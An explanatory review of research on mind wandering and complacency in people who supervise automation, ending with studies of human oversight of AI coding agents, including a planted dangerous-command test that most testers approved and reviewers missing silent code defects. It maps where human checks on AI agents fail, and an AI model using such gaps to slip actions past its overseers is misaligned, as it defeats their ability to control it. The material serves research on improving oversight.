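Researchers could avoid most of these problems by changing people's thoughts and then counting the signals they miss. Antrobus and colleagues tried this in 1966, during the Vietnam War. According to the forced-error paper, they played male university students a fake news report that their student status would no longer protect them from the draft, and then gave them a vigilance task. These students reported more off-task thoughts than a comparison group but did not perform significantly worse.

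This is the most direct evidence against a causal role, and it is surprising, because people find it hard to stop thinking about a fear like being sent to war. But bad news can also make people more alert, which might have offset the distraction. The students also reported their thoughts only after the task, so it is unclear how much more their minds had wandered while they were watching for signals.

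*Mind wandering on command* (2024) used a gentler method in three experiments with 336 people. Participants pressed the space bar in time with a steady tone through four blocks, and before each block the experimenters told them to let their minds wander for 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured how uneven the presses were, how many presses participants missed, and what they reported when asked about their thoughts during the task. This method is hard to use as a test of cause because someone told to daydream for 80 percent of the time may take it as permission to stop trying, and more missed presses could then come from less effort.

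A decisive experiment would change people's thoughts without changing how hard they try or how alert they are. Before a long watch, researchers could ask a random half of the participants to list everything they had to do in the next few days, as Shelat and colleagues did to encourage mind wandering. The others could list things they had already finished, which takes as much effort but leaves less to think about. Neither group would see thought probes during the watch. Two more groups, one for each list, would answer probes and questions about tiredness and motivation, to check that the lists had changed people's thoughts and little else.

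The signals should vary in strength so that psychometric curves can separate lapses from greater caution. If mind wandering causes lapses, people with unfinished business should miss more of even the strongest signals. To show that it also causes the vigilance decrement, the researchers would need to find that the difference in misses between the groups grew during the watch as the difference in mind wandering grew. Equal numbers of misses would count against a causal role only if the lists had greatly changed how often people's minds wandered. A rest break could not replace the lists, because it might relieve tiredness as well as interrupt mind wandering.

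Such an experiment would need many participants. At a lapse rate of about 6 percent, like the one Gyles and colleagues estimated, someone who saw 20 very strong signals would miss about one on average. If mind wandering doubled that rate, they would miss two or three.

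## Does a reliable system make its supervisor's mind wander?

In most experiments on mind wandering, people do a dull task without automation, so the results don't show whether a reliable machine makes its supervisor's mind wander. Gouraud and colleagues suggested in 2017 that it might, because trusting the machine frees working memory, which unrelated thoughts then fill. If so, a more reliable machine should make supervisors both more complacent and more likely to daydream. The same researchers later tested this with a simulated drone. Stephen Casner of NASA and the decoupling theorist Jonathan Schooler studied airline pilots.

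### Flying a drone by hand and by autopilot

*Influence of Automation on Mind Wandering Frequency in Sustained Attention* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) compares how often people's minds wandered when they flew a drone themselves and when they supervised an autopilot. Gouraud's doctoral thesis, *Mind wandering dynamic in automated environments* (2018), describes the experiment in full.

Seventeen volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, watched a drone on a radar screen. About every 45 seconds, an obstacle lay in its path. In one session, the volunteers steered round the obstacles themselves, clicking one button to turn left or right and another to return to course. In the other session, on a different day, an autopilot made both decisions and the volunteers clicked to acknowledge each one. If the autopilot turned toward another obstacle, they had to click a button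 to make the drone descend.

The autopilot took over the decisions, but people still had to click acknowledgements, which kept their hands about equally busy in both sessions. A difference in mind wandering therefore could not come from having nothing to press. About every two minutes, people reported on a second screen whether their attention had been on the task, on something related to it (such as how well they were doing), on something unrelated, or on an outside distraction such as a noise.

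With the autopilot on, people reported unrelated thoughts at 32 percent of the probes in the first ten minutes and 36 percent in the next ten. The rate then rose to 64 percent and was still 62 percent in the last block. When the same people steered by hand, the rate did not change significantly.

Time on task alone cannot explain this, because both sessions lasted equally long. The autopilot session probably wasn't more exhausting either, since people rated its mental demand at 4.8 on average on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 8.2 for steering by hand. But people may have daydreamed because the work was easy rather than because it was automated. Gouraud replies that the autopilot session was just as easy in its first 20 minutes, when people's minds wandered no more than in the manual session. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because newcomers may need 20 minutes to find out how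 little attention a task requires.

Gouraud offers two explanations. The first is complacency. The autopilot made no mistakes for half an hour, so people may have decided that it did not need supervision. The second is a loss of *agency*, the feeling that one's actions cause what happens. People who only acknowledge a system's decisions may stop caring about the result and start thinking about their own concerns.

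The autopilot made its only mistake at the end of the third ten-minute block. If people's minds had wandered because they trusted the autopilot, the mistake should have brought some of them back to the task, but they reported almost as much unrelated thought afterwards as before. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because one mistake may not reduce trust much and the experimenters did not ask people how much they trusted the autopilot.

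### An autopilot that was often wrong

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian designed their next experiment, reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), to test complacency. Sixteen new volunteers supervised the autopilot for 50 minutes on each of two days. On one day it turned the wrong way at 27 of the 67 obstacles (40 percent), and on the other at five (7 percent). At each probe, people also rated their trust in the autopilot and their mental effort from 1 to 5.

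People noticed the difference between the autopilots. They trusted the better one more (3.82 on average, compared with 2.93) and found it slightly less demanding to supervise (1.66 compared with 1.88). Averaged over both days, they reported unrelated thoughts at 30 percent of probes in the first ten minutes and 47 percent in the last ten. Neither the level nor the rise depended significantly on the autopilot's reliability, and people's trust ratings did not predict their mind wandering.

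This is the most direct test so far of whether trust makes a supervisor's mind wander, and the result counts against the 2017 proposal. But the experiment was small, with 16 people each giving 20 answers per day, so chance could easily hide a difference of 8 percentage points. Gouraud and colleagues calculated that they were very unlikely to have missed a real effect, but they were testing whether trust ratings varied with what people were thinking about, not whether reliability affected mind wandering. The calculation also relied on the experiment's own results, a method that they acknowledge has critics.

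The timing of the mistakes weakens the test further. The better autopilot made its first mistake at the 24th obstacle, about 18 minutes into the session, and three of its five mistakes came in the last ten minutes. It failed at roughly one obstacle in five during those ten minutes, so the difference in reliability between the two autopilots was smallest when people's minds wandered most.

Neither autopilot was reliable by the standards of real equipment. Even the better one failed about once every ten minutes, and people were far from fully trusting it. In the earlier experiment, where the autopilot made a single mistake, the share of probes at which people reported unrelated thoughts rose above 60 percent. So reliability may matter only when failures are very rare. But different people took part in the two experiments, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figures could be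 the same.

Gouraud and colleagues point out that their volunteers were novices and that complacency may take longer to develop. Real operators spend thousands of hours with a system. Gouraud and colleagues also return to the loss of agency, which would fit both experiments because volunteers made more decisions when they steered by hand than when they supervised, but had equally little control over a good autopilot and a bad one. Nobody measured how much in control the volunteers felt, so this explanation remains a guess.

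It is also unclear whether the better autopilot made anyone complacent. According to the paper, people detected an average of 23.41 mistakes by the better autopilot and 4.60 by the worse one. But the better autopilot made only five mistakes, so the two figures appear to be swapped. If so, people caught 92 percent of the better autopilot's mistakes and 87 percent of the worse one's, even though they trusted the better one more.

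That fits the 1993 finding that constant reliability did no harm when people had nothing else to do, since the drone supervisors had no other work either. The mistakes were also easy to see, because an orange circle appeared around any obstacle the drone came too close to. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that moderately higher trust does not greatly increase mind wandering, but much weaker evidence about people who trust a machine so much that they have stopped checking it.

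### Reminders that people could rely on

A recent memory experiment with a larger group separates reliance from mind wandering. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) had 320 students decide whether strings of letters were words. The students also had to remember to press the space bar when certain words appeared and then type the word they had learned to pair with each, such as MANOR for DUNE. Two of three groups always got on-screen reminders in the first round. Before the second round, the experimenters told one of these groups that reminders were certain to appear and the other that there was a 50 percent chance. The third group never expected any.

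Students answered thought probes before any of the special words appeared. In the second round, those who were sure they would get a reminder were thinking about the words they had to remember at about 15 percent of the probes, compared with about 40 percent for students without reminders. But they reported unrelated thoughts at about 10 percent of the probes, similar to the other students. The attention freed by the reminders went mostly to the word task they were doing.

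Relying on the reminders also seems to have made students more likely to forget when the reminders didn't come. Students who were told they would definitely get reminders, but didn't, remembered what to do for only 15 percent of the special words, compared with 29 percent among students who had never expected help. Dupre and Ball consider the evidence for this difference only suggestive.

The students were not supervising anything, and they could turn the attention they saved to another task. A control room operator on a quiet night may have no other task, and so might daydream instead. Still, the experiment shows that people can depend on a reliable aid without daydreaming more. An operator with a report to write, for example, might stop checking the gauges and concentrate on the report.

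### Airline pilots in a simulator

Pilots have far more experience with reliable automation than the drone volunteers had. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747 pilots to fly an approach route into New York in a full flight simulator. The pilots could let the computer manage the descent or plan it themselves and enter each altitude. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally, or about something else, such as dinner.

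With more automation, pilots thought less about the task at hand (27 percent of probes compared with 50) and more about the rest of the flight (56 percent compared with 29). Designers hope automation will have this effect. Unrelated thoughts were no more common with more automation (18 percent compared with 21). But pilots chose the level of automation themselves, and some may have chosen less because it helped them to concentrate.

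Whether the flight was going well and whether anyone was operating the controls mattered more. Pilots had unrelated thoughts at 21 percent of the probes when they were on course to meet an altitude and speed requirement, and at 7 percent when they were about to miss one. They had them at 2 percent of the probes while one of the two pilots was entering something into the automation, and at 25 percent at other times. The 7 percent figure rests on only two answers and the 2 percent figure on one, and the two circumstances often occurred together, so it is hard to say which was more important.

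Casner and Schooler suggest that removing the remaining faults from cockpit automation might just lead pilots to think more about unrelated things. That is plausible if each fault gives pilots something to do. The drone experiment is weak evidence against it, because its volunteers had to click on two acknowledgements per obstacle even when the autopilot was right. In a real cockpit, a more reliable autopilot would leave its supervisor idle for longer.

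In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied sixteen 747 pilots, with nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience on average, as each monitored a colleague flying a simulator. The monitoring pilots had to call out as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude, a routine duty on every flight. They missed 35 of the 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made every callout.

The pilots' performance did not decline over time. The flights averaged only 16.5 minutes, but laboratory studies often find that most of the vigilance decrement occurs within the first 15. Casner and Schooler think the pilots avoided the decrement because other duties kept interrupting their monitoring. Those duties also caused pilots to miss callouts. They made 82 percent of the callouts that came due when they were free, but only 42 percent of those that came due while they were talking or operating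 equipment.

The pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 36 percent of the probes, and just as often at the start of a flight as later. The drone volunteers' minds wandered more after 20 minutes. Casner and Schooler's explanation is that experienced pilots already know how rarely a flight needs their attention, while newcomers have to learn it. However, the flights were too short to show whether the pilots' minds would also have wandered more after 20 minutes.

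Pilots seem to have had some control over when their minds wandered. Late in a flight, air traffic control assigns altitudes one at a time, and pilots wait in between. In this phase, 84 percent of the unrelated thoughts pilots reported came during the waits, when there was no callout to miss. Earlier in the descent, one altitude follows directly after another, and only 39 percent of unrelated thoughts came when there was no callout to miss.

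These figures overstate how well the pilots kept unrelated thoughts to the waits, because many of the probes also fell during waits. By the paper's own counts, waits accounted for 81 of 110 probes in the late phase, or 74 percent (the paper prints 84), and 31 percent in the earlier phase. Over both phases, pilots had unrelated thoughts at 43 percent of probes during waits and 31 percent when a callout was coming up, so they favored the waits only modestly.

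It is also hard to tell how many callouts pilots missed because their minds were wandering. In the earlier phase, they had made 68 percent of callouts when they reported unrelated thoughts at the next probe, compared with 91 percent when they reported being on task. In the late phase the pattern reversed, with 92 percent made when they reported unrelated thoughts and 70 percent when they reported being on task. Casner and Schooler attribute the reversal to pilots letting their minds wander once they had made the callout. But the next probe could come almost two minutes after a callout, and what pilots reported at the probe before a callout did not predict whether they would make it.

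Casner and Schooler link 14 of the 35 missed callouts to mind wandering and 15 to other duties, with six counted under both. The mind-wandering share, 40 percent, is only slightly higher than the 36 percent of probes at which pilots were off task. But pilots were busy with other duties at only 19 percent of callouts, and 43 percent of the misses happened then. The evidence that other duties caused misses is therefore much stronger. The remaining 12 misses had no explanation, though pilots may have been daydreaming or doing mental arithmetic at moments when nobody asked what they were thinking about.

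The study found no significant difference in how often the monitoring pilots had unrelated thoughts when their colleague used the highest level of automation compared with flying by hand. The paper gives the rates as 37 and 33 percent respectively, though its counts imply the reverse. The pilots' own role made more difference. At the highest level of automation, the same pilots had unrelated thoughts at 21 percent of probes when they were in charge of flying and at 41 percent when they were only monitoring. Elsewhere the paper reports 34 unrelated thoughts in 102 probes for what seems to be the same monitoring condition, which would lower the 41 percent to 33.

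Pilots in both roles were mostly watching a computer fly the aircraft, and they were busy with other duties about equally often. The difference may be that one of them was responsible for the flight. This fits the idea that people's minds wander when they feel they can't control the outcome, and it would explain why changing the machine's reliability had so little effect on the drone volunteers.

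In a questionnaire in Gouraud's thesis, pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also reported more problems with their autopilots. Both measures are self-reported, so the link may exist because pilots who readily admit to daydreaming also readily admit to trouble with the autopilot.

### What the eyes and the brain show

Experimenters can also look for physical signs of mind wandering. When people in the drone reliability experiment were thinking about something unrelated, their pupils averaged 3.75 millimeters across, compared with 3.93 when they were focused, and they blinked about seven times a minute instead of five. They also rated the task as less demanding at those times (1.59 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.97).

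Gouraud and colleagues interpret these results as signs of decoupling from the task. The changes were small, though, and drowsiness can also narrow the pupils and make people blink more. In the experiment with manual and automatic flying, the difference in pupil size did not grow as the session went on, which counts slightly against drowsiness.

People failed to acknowledge only one or two of the autopilot's roughly 134 maneuvers on each day, although they were thinking about unrelated things at more than a third of the probes. The experimenters found no sign that people missed more acknowledgements when they had unrelated thoughts than when they were focused, but with so few misses, and so few probes just after a maneuver, the experiment would probably not have detected a difference. It does show that people can still notice a drone changing course while their minds wander, when they have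 at least four seconds to respond.

The statistics for thoughts *about* the task are confusing. Gouraud and colleagues report significantly fewer missed acknowledgements when people had such thoughts than when they were focused, but then explain why there might be more. They suggest that people who had just made a mistake were still thinking about it when the probe appeared. They also caution that they did not design the experiment to study performance.

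Brain recordings give clearer evidence of decoupling in supervisors. *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* describes a third drone experiment, which analyzed data from 15 people. The autopilot made mistakes at two of 70 obstacles, and people also pressed a key whenever they heard a beep. During unrelated thoughts, their early brain response to the beeps (N1) was weaker, and their alpha rhythm was stronger toward the back of the head. Both results are consistent with weaker processing of sights and sounds. But people's brains followed a pulsing background noise equally well whatever they were thinking about, so mind wandering did not affect the response to every sound in the same way.

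Ficarella and colleagues tried to separate disengagement during a long wait from the loss of vigilance over a long session, two states that usually occur together. During a 90-minute cockpit task, they examined the eyes of 12 volunteers in the four seconds before each autopilot change, when nothing important was happening on the screen.

After longer waits, people moved their eyes less often and looked at each spot for slightly longer. The researchers estimated that people made about 10 percent fewer eye movements after the longest wait than after the shortest. By contrast, each look became shorter as the session went on, and people blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, though this result depended on the statistical model.

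Ficarella and colleagues suggest that mind wandering could explain the effect of long waits, but they did not ask people what they were thinking. The drone experiments give some reason to doubt this explanation, because in them mind wandering went with more blinking and no measurable change in eye movements or in the length of each look. That pattern is closer to what Ficarella and colleagues found late in a session than to what they found after long waits, when people blinked slightly less. People may scan the screen less during a long wait to save effort, whether or not their minds are wandering.

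None of these signs can yet reliably warn that a supervisor has stopped paying attention. When Ficarella and colleagues used eye measurements to predict whether someone's next response would be fast or slow, their predictions were right at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People's accuracy stayed at about 90 percent throughout, but the analysis left out changes that people did not respond to, which would include a supervisor's most serious failures.

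Knowing where people look is more useful when complacency is suspected. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a driving simulator. People looked mostly at the road when they drove by hand. When the car drove itself, they spent longer looking at a tablet beside them, although they had no other task. The paper also cites a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75 percent of their gaze at the road when driving by hand and 41 percent when the car was driving.

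Cai and colleagues cite other research in which drivers who trusted automation more looked at the road less. Complacent drivers would be expected to do this, but looking at the road less doesn't prove complacency. The tablet in the simulator showed the speed limit, hazards ahead and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so a good supervisor would often look away from the road to check it.

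### Telling mind wandering, complacency and distraction apart

Mind wandering and complacency differ most clearly in how other work affects them. In the 1993 experiment, people neglected a constantly reliable program only when they had other tasks. Mind wandering, by contrast, is less frequent when people have other work. The monitoring pilots had unrelated thoughts at 10 percent of probes when they were busy with other duties and at 43 percent when they were not.

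One supervisor may experience both complacency and mind wandering at different times of day. An operator who has learned to trust a controller may neglect its gauges during a busy morning to write reports. On a quiet night, the same operator may look at the gauges for an hour while thinking about a holiday. Giving the operator more to do would probably reduce the daydreaming, but it could make the neglect worse.

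Outside distraction can look like complacency because in both cases attention goes to another task, but a distracted person has little choice about it. A pilot who misses a callout while answering air traffic control may trust the automation no more than anyone else. To attribute the miss to complacency, an investigator would need evidence that the pilot also checked the automation too little when air traffic control wasn't calling.

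Reliability might still increase mind wandering indirectly, because a machine that seldom fails gives its supervisor less to do. Experiments have shown that people's minds wander more when they have nothing to do, but not that reliability increases mind wandering in this way. To test this, researchers could compare autopilots that fail equally often but need different amounts of routine input, and autopilots that need the same input but fail at very different rates.

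In the table, "shown" means that at least one study has measured the effect, even if only in a small group. "Inferred" means that the effect follows from an explanation or from indirect evidence.

| | Mind wandering | Complacency | Outside distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Shown: long supervision of an autopilot; moments with nothing to do | Shown: constant reliability while other tasks need attention | Shown: radio calls, conversation or work on other equipment |
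| **Gaze** | Inferred: may stay on the display while the person takes in less | Shown: fewer looks at the underlying readings when automation is on. Inferred: trust is the reason | Inferred: often moves to the other job, but can stay on the display during a conversation |
| **Awareness** | Shown: people often fail to notice it, at least when reading | Inferred: people may know that they check less, but not that they check too little | Inferred: people know that they are busy, but may forget what they were watching for |
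| **Effect of a more reliable system** | Shown: no clear increase when failures fell from 40 to 7 percent. Inferred: possible increase when failures are very rare, through idleness | Shown: worse detection when reliability stays constant and other tasks compete | Inferred: little direct effect |
| **Effect of other tasks** | Shown: less mind wandering while pilots were busy | Shown: more missed failures | Shown: callouts made fell from 82 to 42 percent when pilots were busy |
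| **Telltale measure** | Shown: off-task answers to thought probes, along with smaller pupils and weaker brain responses to sounds | Inferred: fewer checks than the failure rate and the stakes warrant | Shown: speech or other visible activity at the moment of the miss |

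## Do these findings apply to people who supervise AI agents?

The people in these experiments watched clocks, gauges and autopilots for signals that mostly disappeared within seconds. Some people who supervise AI agents also have to catch brief signals, while others review a finished report that they can reread later. A calculation shows how much this difference matters when the supervisor's mind wanders.

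### How long an error stays in view

Suppose that a supervisor is off task 47 percent of the time, as the drone volunteers were by the end of their sessions, and that episodes of mind wandering last 15 seconds on average. If the supervisor takes in nothing during an episode, they will miss any signal that begins and ends within it.

The 15 seconds is an assumption. So is the spread of lengths, which is exponential here: there are many short episodes and a few long ones, and an episode is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has lasted. The chance of missing a signal that lasts t seconds is then

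0.47 × e^(−t/15)

A 3-second signal falls entirely within an episode about 38 percent of the time, and a 60-second signal about 1 percent of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how long these episodes last in people who supervise agents, so the table also shows results for longer episodes.

| Signal lasts | Missed if episodes average 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 38% | 43% | 45% |
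| 10 seconds | 24% | 34% | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 1% | 6% | 17% |

The length of the episodes makes little difference to very brief signals, but a great deal to signals that last a minute.

The percentages in the table are closer to upper limits than to predictions, because they are based on the overly pessimistic assumption that the supervisor takes in nothing. On that assumption, the drone volunteers should have missed over a quarter of the autopilot's maneuvers, but they acknowledged nearly all of them.

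A supervisor can miss an error in finished work even though it stays on the screen for as long as they like. They look at each line for only a few seconds, and if their mind is elsewhere during that time, they may not go back. Taken literally, the formula implies that such misses should almost never happen. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026) cites a review by D'Mello and Mills on how mind wandering impairs reading comprehension, and readers too can nearly always look at a sentence again.

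A reviewer can also approve work without opening the file, and a defect that triggers no warning gives them no reason to open it. Someone watching a gauge has to be attentive when the needle moves, but a reviewer decides how long to look and may miss an error by stopping early.

### Watching an agent work

Watching an agent live resembles the clock test, but it often doesn't last long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, from when the agent started working to when it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who watches a typical turn and then types a new instruction changes activity far more often than Mackworth's watchers did, so the vigilance decrement may be smaller.

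Many people who use AI agents don't watch them for the whole run. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was "looking at the wrong folder". But eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven looked at their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan their time because they could not tell whether a run would take five seconds or an hour.

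One of these users said they often failed to notice that a run had finished, even though they were watching for it. That sounds like decoupling, since the screen was in view. But the interviewees also found the agent's running record of its actions very hard to follow, which may explain the misses instead. We can't tell from an interview what someone was thinking when they missed something. Another interviewee, who had no technical background, could not judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." This differs from the complacency in the 1993 flight experiment, where people were able to check the machine.

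Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic sees this as a sign of "active monitoring", in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

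This is some evidence against the simplest version of complacency, in which people who come to trust an agent stop looking at what it does, but it is only weak evidence that they watch well. An interruption shows that someone noticed something, but the data don't include the errors that nobody noticed. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, so they may always have worked differently from people who stopped.

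### Approving one command at a time

An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people are very bad at supervising AI agents by answering their requests for permission. Fleeting signals are probably not the main problem here, because a request waits until the user answers it, so a user whose mind has wandered can return to it without having missed anything.

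A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent in a specially built test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. By comparison, the people who watched Mackworth's clock caught more than half of the double jumps, each of which lasted about a second.

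Mind wandering alone is unlikely to explain such a low rate. If the testers had been off task as often as the drone volunteers, and had approved every request that appeared during those times without reading it, they would still have read the other 53 percent and could have refused the dangerous ones. They would have had to be off task 86 percent of the time to let 86 percent of the dangerous commands through this way. Most of the testers who approved the command must have had some other reason, such as habit, trust in the agent or not understanding what the command would do.

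They may also have thought that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and might refuse more often. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works poorly. Even so, a rate of 13.6 percent is far too low to call these approvals reliable.

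The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could also reflect growing trust, because testers who had answered more requests had also seen the agent ask for permission many times without causing trouble. Tiredness and trust would have grown together, as in the experiment with a single failure in half an hour. People who click quickly, and so reach their fiftieth request sooner, may also have been less careful from the beginning. This is hard to rule out because Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command.

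In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, a rate compatible with both careful and careless reviewing. Anthropic suggests that many people approve by reflex, and points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder. And if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of commands. The experiment with planted commands is therefore more informative.

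Many users have arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 62 percent had at some point turned the checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users decided in advance not to look, rather than losing concentration. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, that choice is sensible for a practice project that someone could rebuild in ten minutes, but complacent if the agent can delete a company's customer records.

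People may soon approve individual actions much less often. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and people review the results in the morning, so supervisors mostly review finished work.

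### Reviewing code that contains a hidden fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. They then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level.

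Each person did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function to meet a list of requirements, and the person could read the code, edit it, run examples or question the agent before submitting it. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task. In another, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining task, it passed the checks but had a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them did not guarantee correct code.

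One task, for example, was to add up what each club member owed, subtracting any refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. The example the agent supplied still gave the right answer, so running it again would not reveal the fault. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the total would equal the charge instead of zero.

People readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 percent). The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. With a different set of defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20 or 60 percent.

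People were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 (79 percent) of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained. In the first round, the average rating was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. After people saw the first round's results, their confidence in the second round was not significantly better at predicting whether they had fixed the defect.

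Asking people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions was somewhat more useful. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught only one of their two silent defects rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught than on the one they missed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who generally gave themselves low ratings, so a manager could not use the ratings to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

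People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62 percent compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But finding the defect must have added some of the extra time, because people then had to repair the code and retest it.

The participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) a minute when they caught the defect than when they missed it. The overall averages showed the opposite pattern, with 147 fixations a minute when people caught a defect and 167 when they missed it. That overall gap probably reflected differences between people more than differences in how well they were checking.

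The glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to use, and a smartwatch's heart and breathing measures did not reliably differ between caught and missed defects. Signs of arousal fell gradually during the session, which fits with people settling in. These measures were averaged over a whole task, so they could not detect a ten-second lapse and are poor evidence for or against brief decoupling.

People fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, whereas simple exhaustion would have made them worse. Seeing their first results before the second round may have helped. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Mackworth's telephone message similarly improved performance halfway through his test. Practice may also have helped.

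A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Trust may have returned after a single success. But only six people had a correct task in between, and for them the silent defect was always the last task of the round, when they may have been keen to finish. Overall, people fixed about 40 percent of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the round.

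### Why the programmers missed the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each task from their messages to the agent, the tests they ran and their edits. The results below cover the 43 silent defects that people failed to fix.

| How far the person got | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
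| Tested a particular requirement, but one that the defect did not affect | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the defect, but did not realize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The most common problem, in 29 of the 43 cases, was shallow checking, where people never tested a particular requirement. Many still did something that felt like a check, which may be why they were so confident. One participant asked the agent to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests and then ran them. Either approach could have worked only if the person had known what the tests left out.

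Some of this was *deliberate offloading*, where people chose to leave the work to the agent. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. An interviewee described not reading the agent's output as a problem of discipline, since they knew they were doing it. Another said that once the AI was doing a good job, "then I become mindless", meaning that they stopped checking. That sounds much more like complacency than daydreaming.

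Outside distraction also came up in the interviews. One person scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background. Another gave the agent an instruction, did something else and came back only to look at the result. Like the operator in Tempe, they had turned their attention to something else on a screen. They may have done so because they trusted the agent, were bored, or had nothing useful to do while they waited.

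Lack of skill also explains some of the misses. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. One participant accepted code after running the tests because they understood what it should produce but not all of how it worked, a problem that paying more attention would not have fully solved. But even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects, and people did much better in the second round, although their knowledge of Python can hardly have changed by then.

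The five people who produced evidence of a defect without realizing it are the most interesting cases for the decoupling hypothesis. Their minds may have wandered just as the result appeared, but they may equally have misunderstood the requirement, or seen that the number was odd and trusted the agent anyway, which would be automation bias. Mind wandering could also have contributed to some of the shallow checks, if people drifted off while reading the code and then ran the supplied example instead.

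Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure mind wandering, with thought probes or otherwise, so their data cannot show whether interviewees' minds wandered. A few interviewees did say that they had stopped evaluating the work without noticing. One said that when busy, they might not realize they were accepting things mindlessly. Another noticed only when an AI cited an article that did not exist. This resembles unnoticed mind wandering, but a person can also fail to notice that they are rushing.

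Professional developers describe some of the same shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers also supervised in ways that have no equivalent in the clock test, such as restricting the agent beforehand and planning the work with it. A person who has helped to write the plan knows more about what to look for later, which could make up for some lapses in attention. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will not be perfect.

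### Too little to do or too much to check

Some researchers see supervising AI agents as the old monitoring problem in a new setting. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to people who supervise agents. They add that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

The experiment with dangerous commands supports the claim about approvals. The claim about skills is harder to judge because it concerns changes over months or years, and the experiments on agents lasted a single session. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and their paper argues for a position without testing it.

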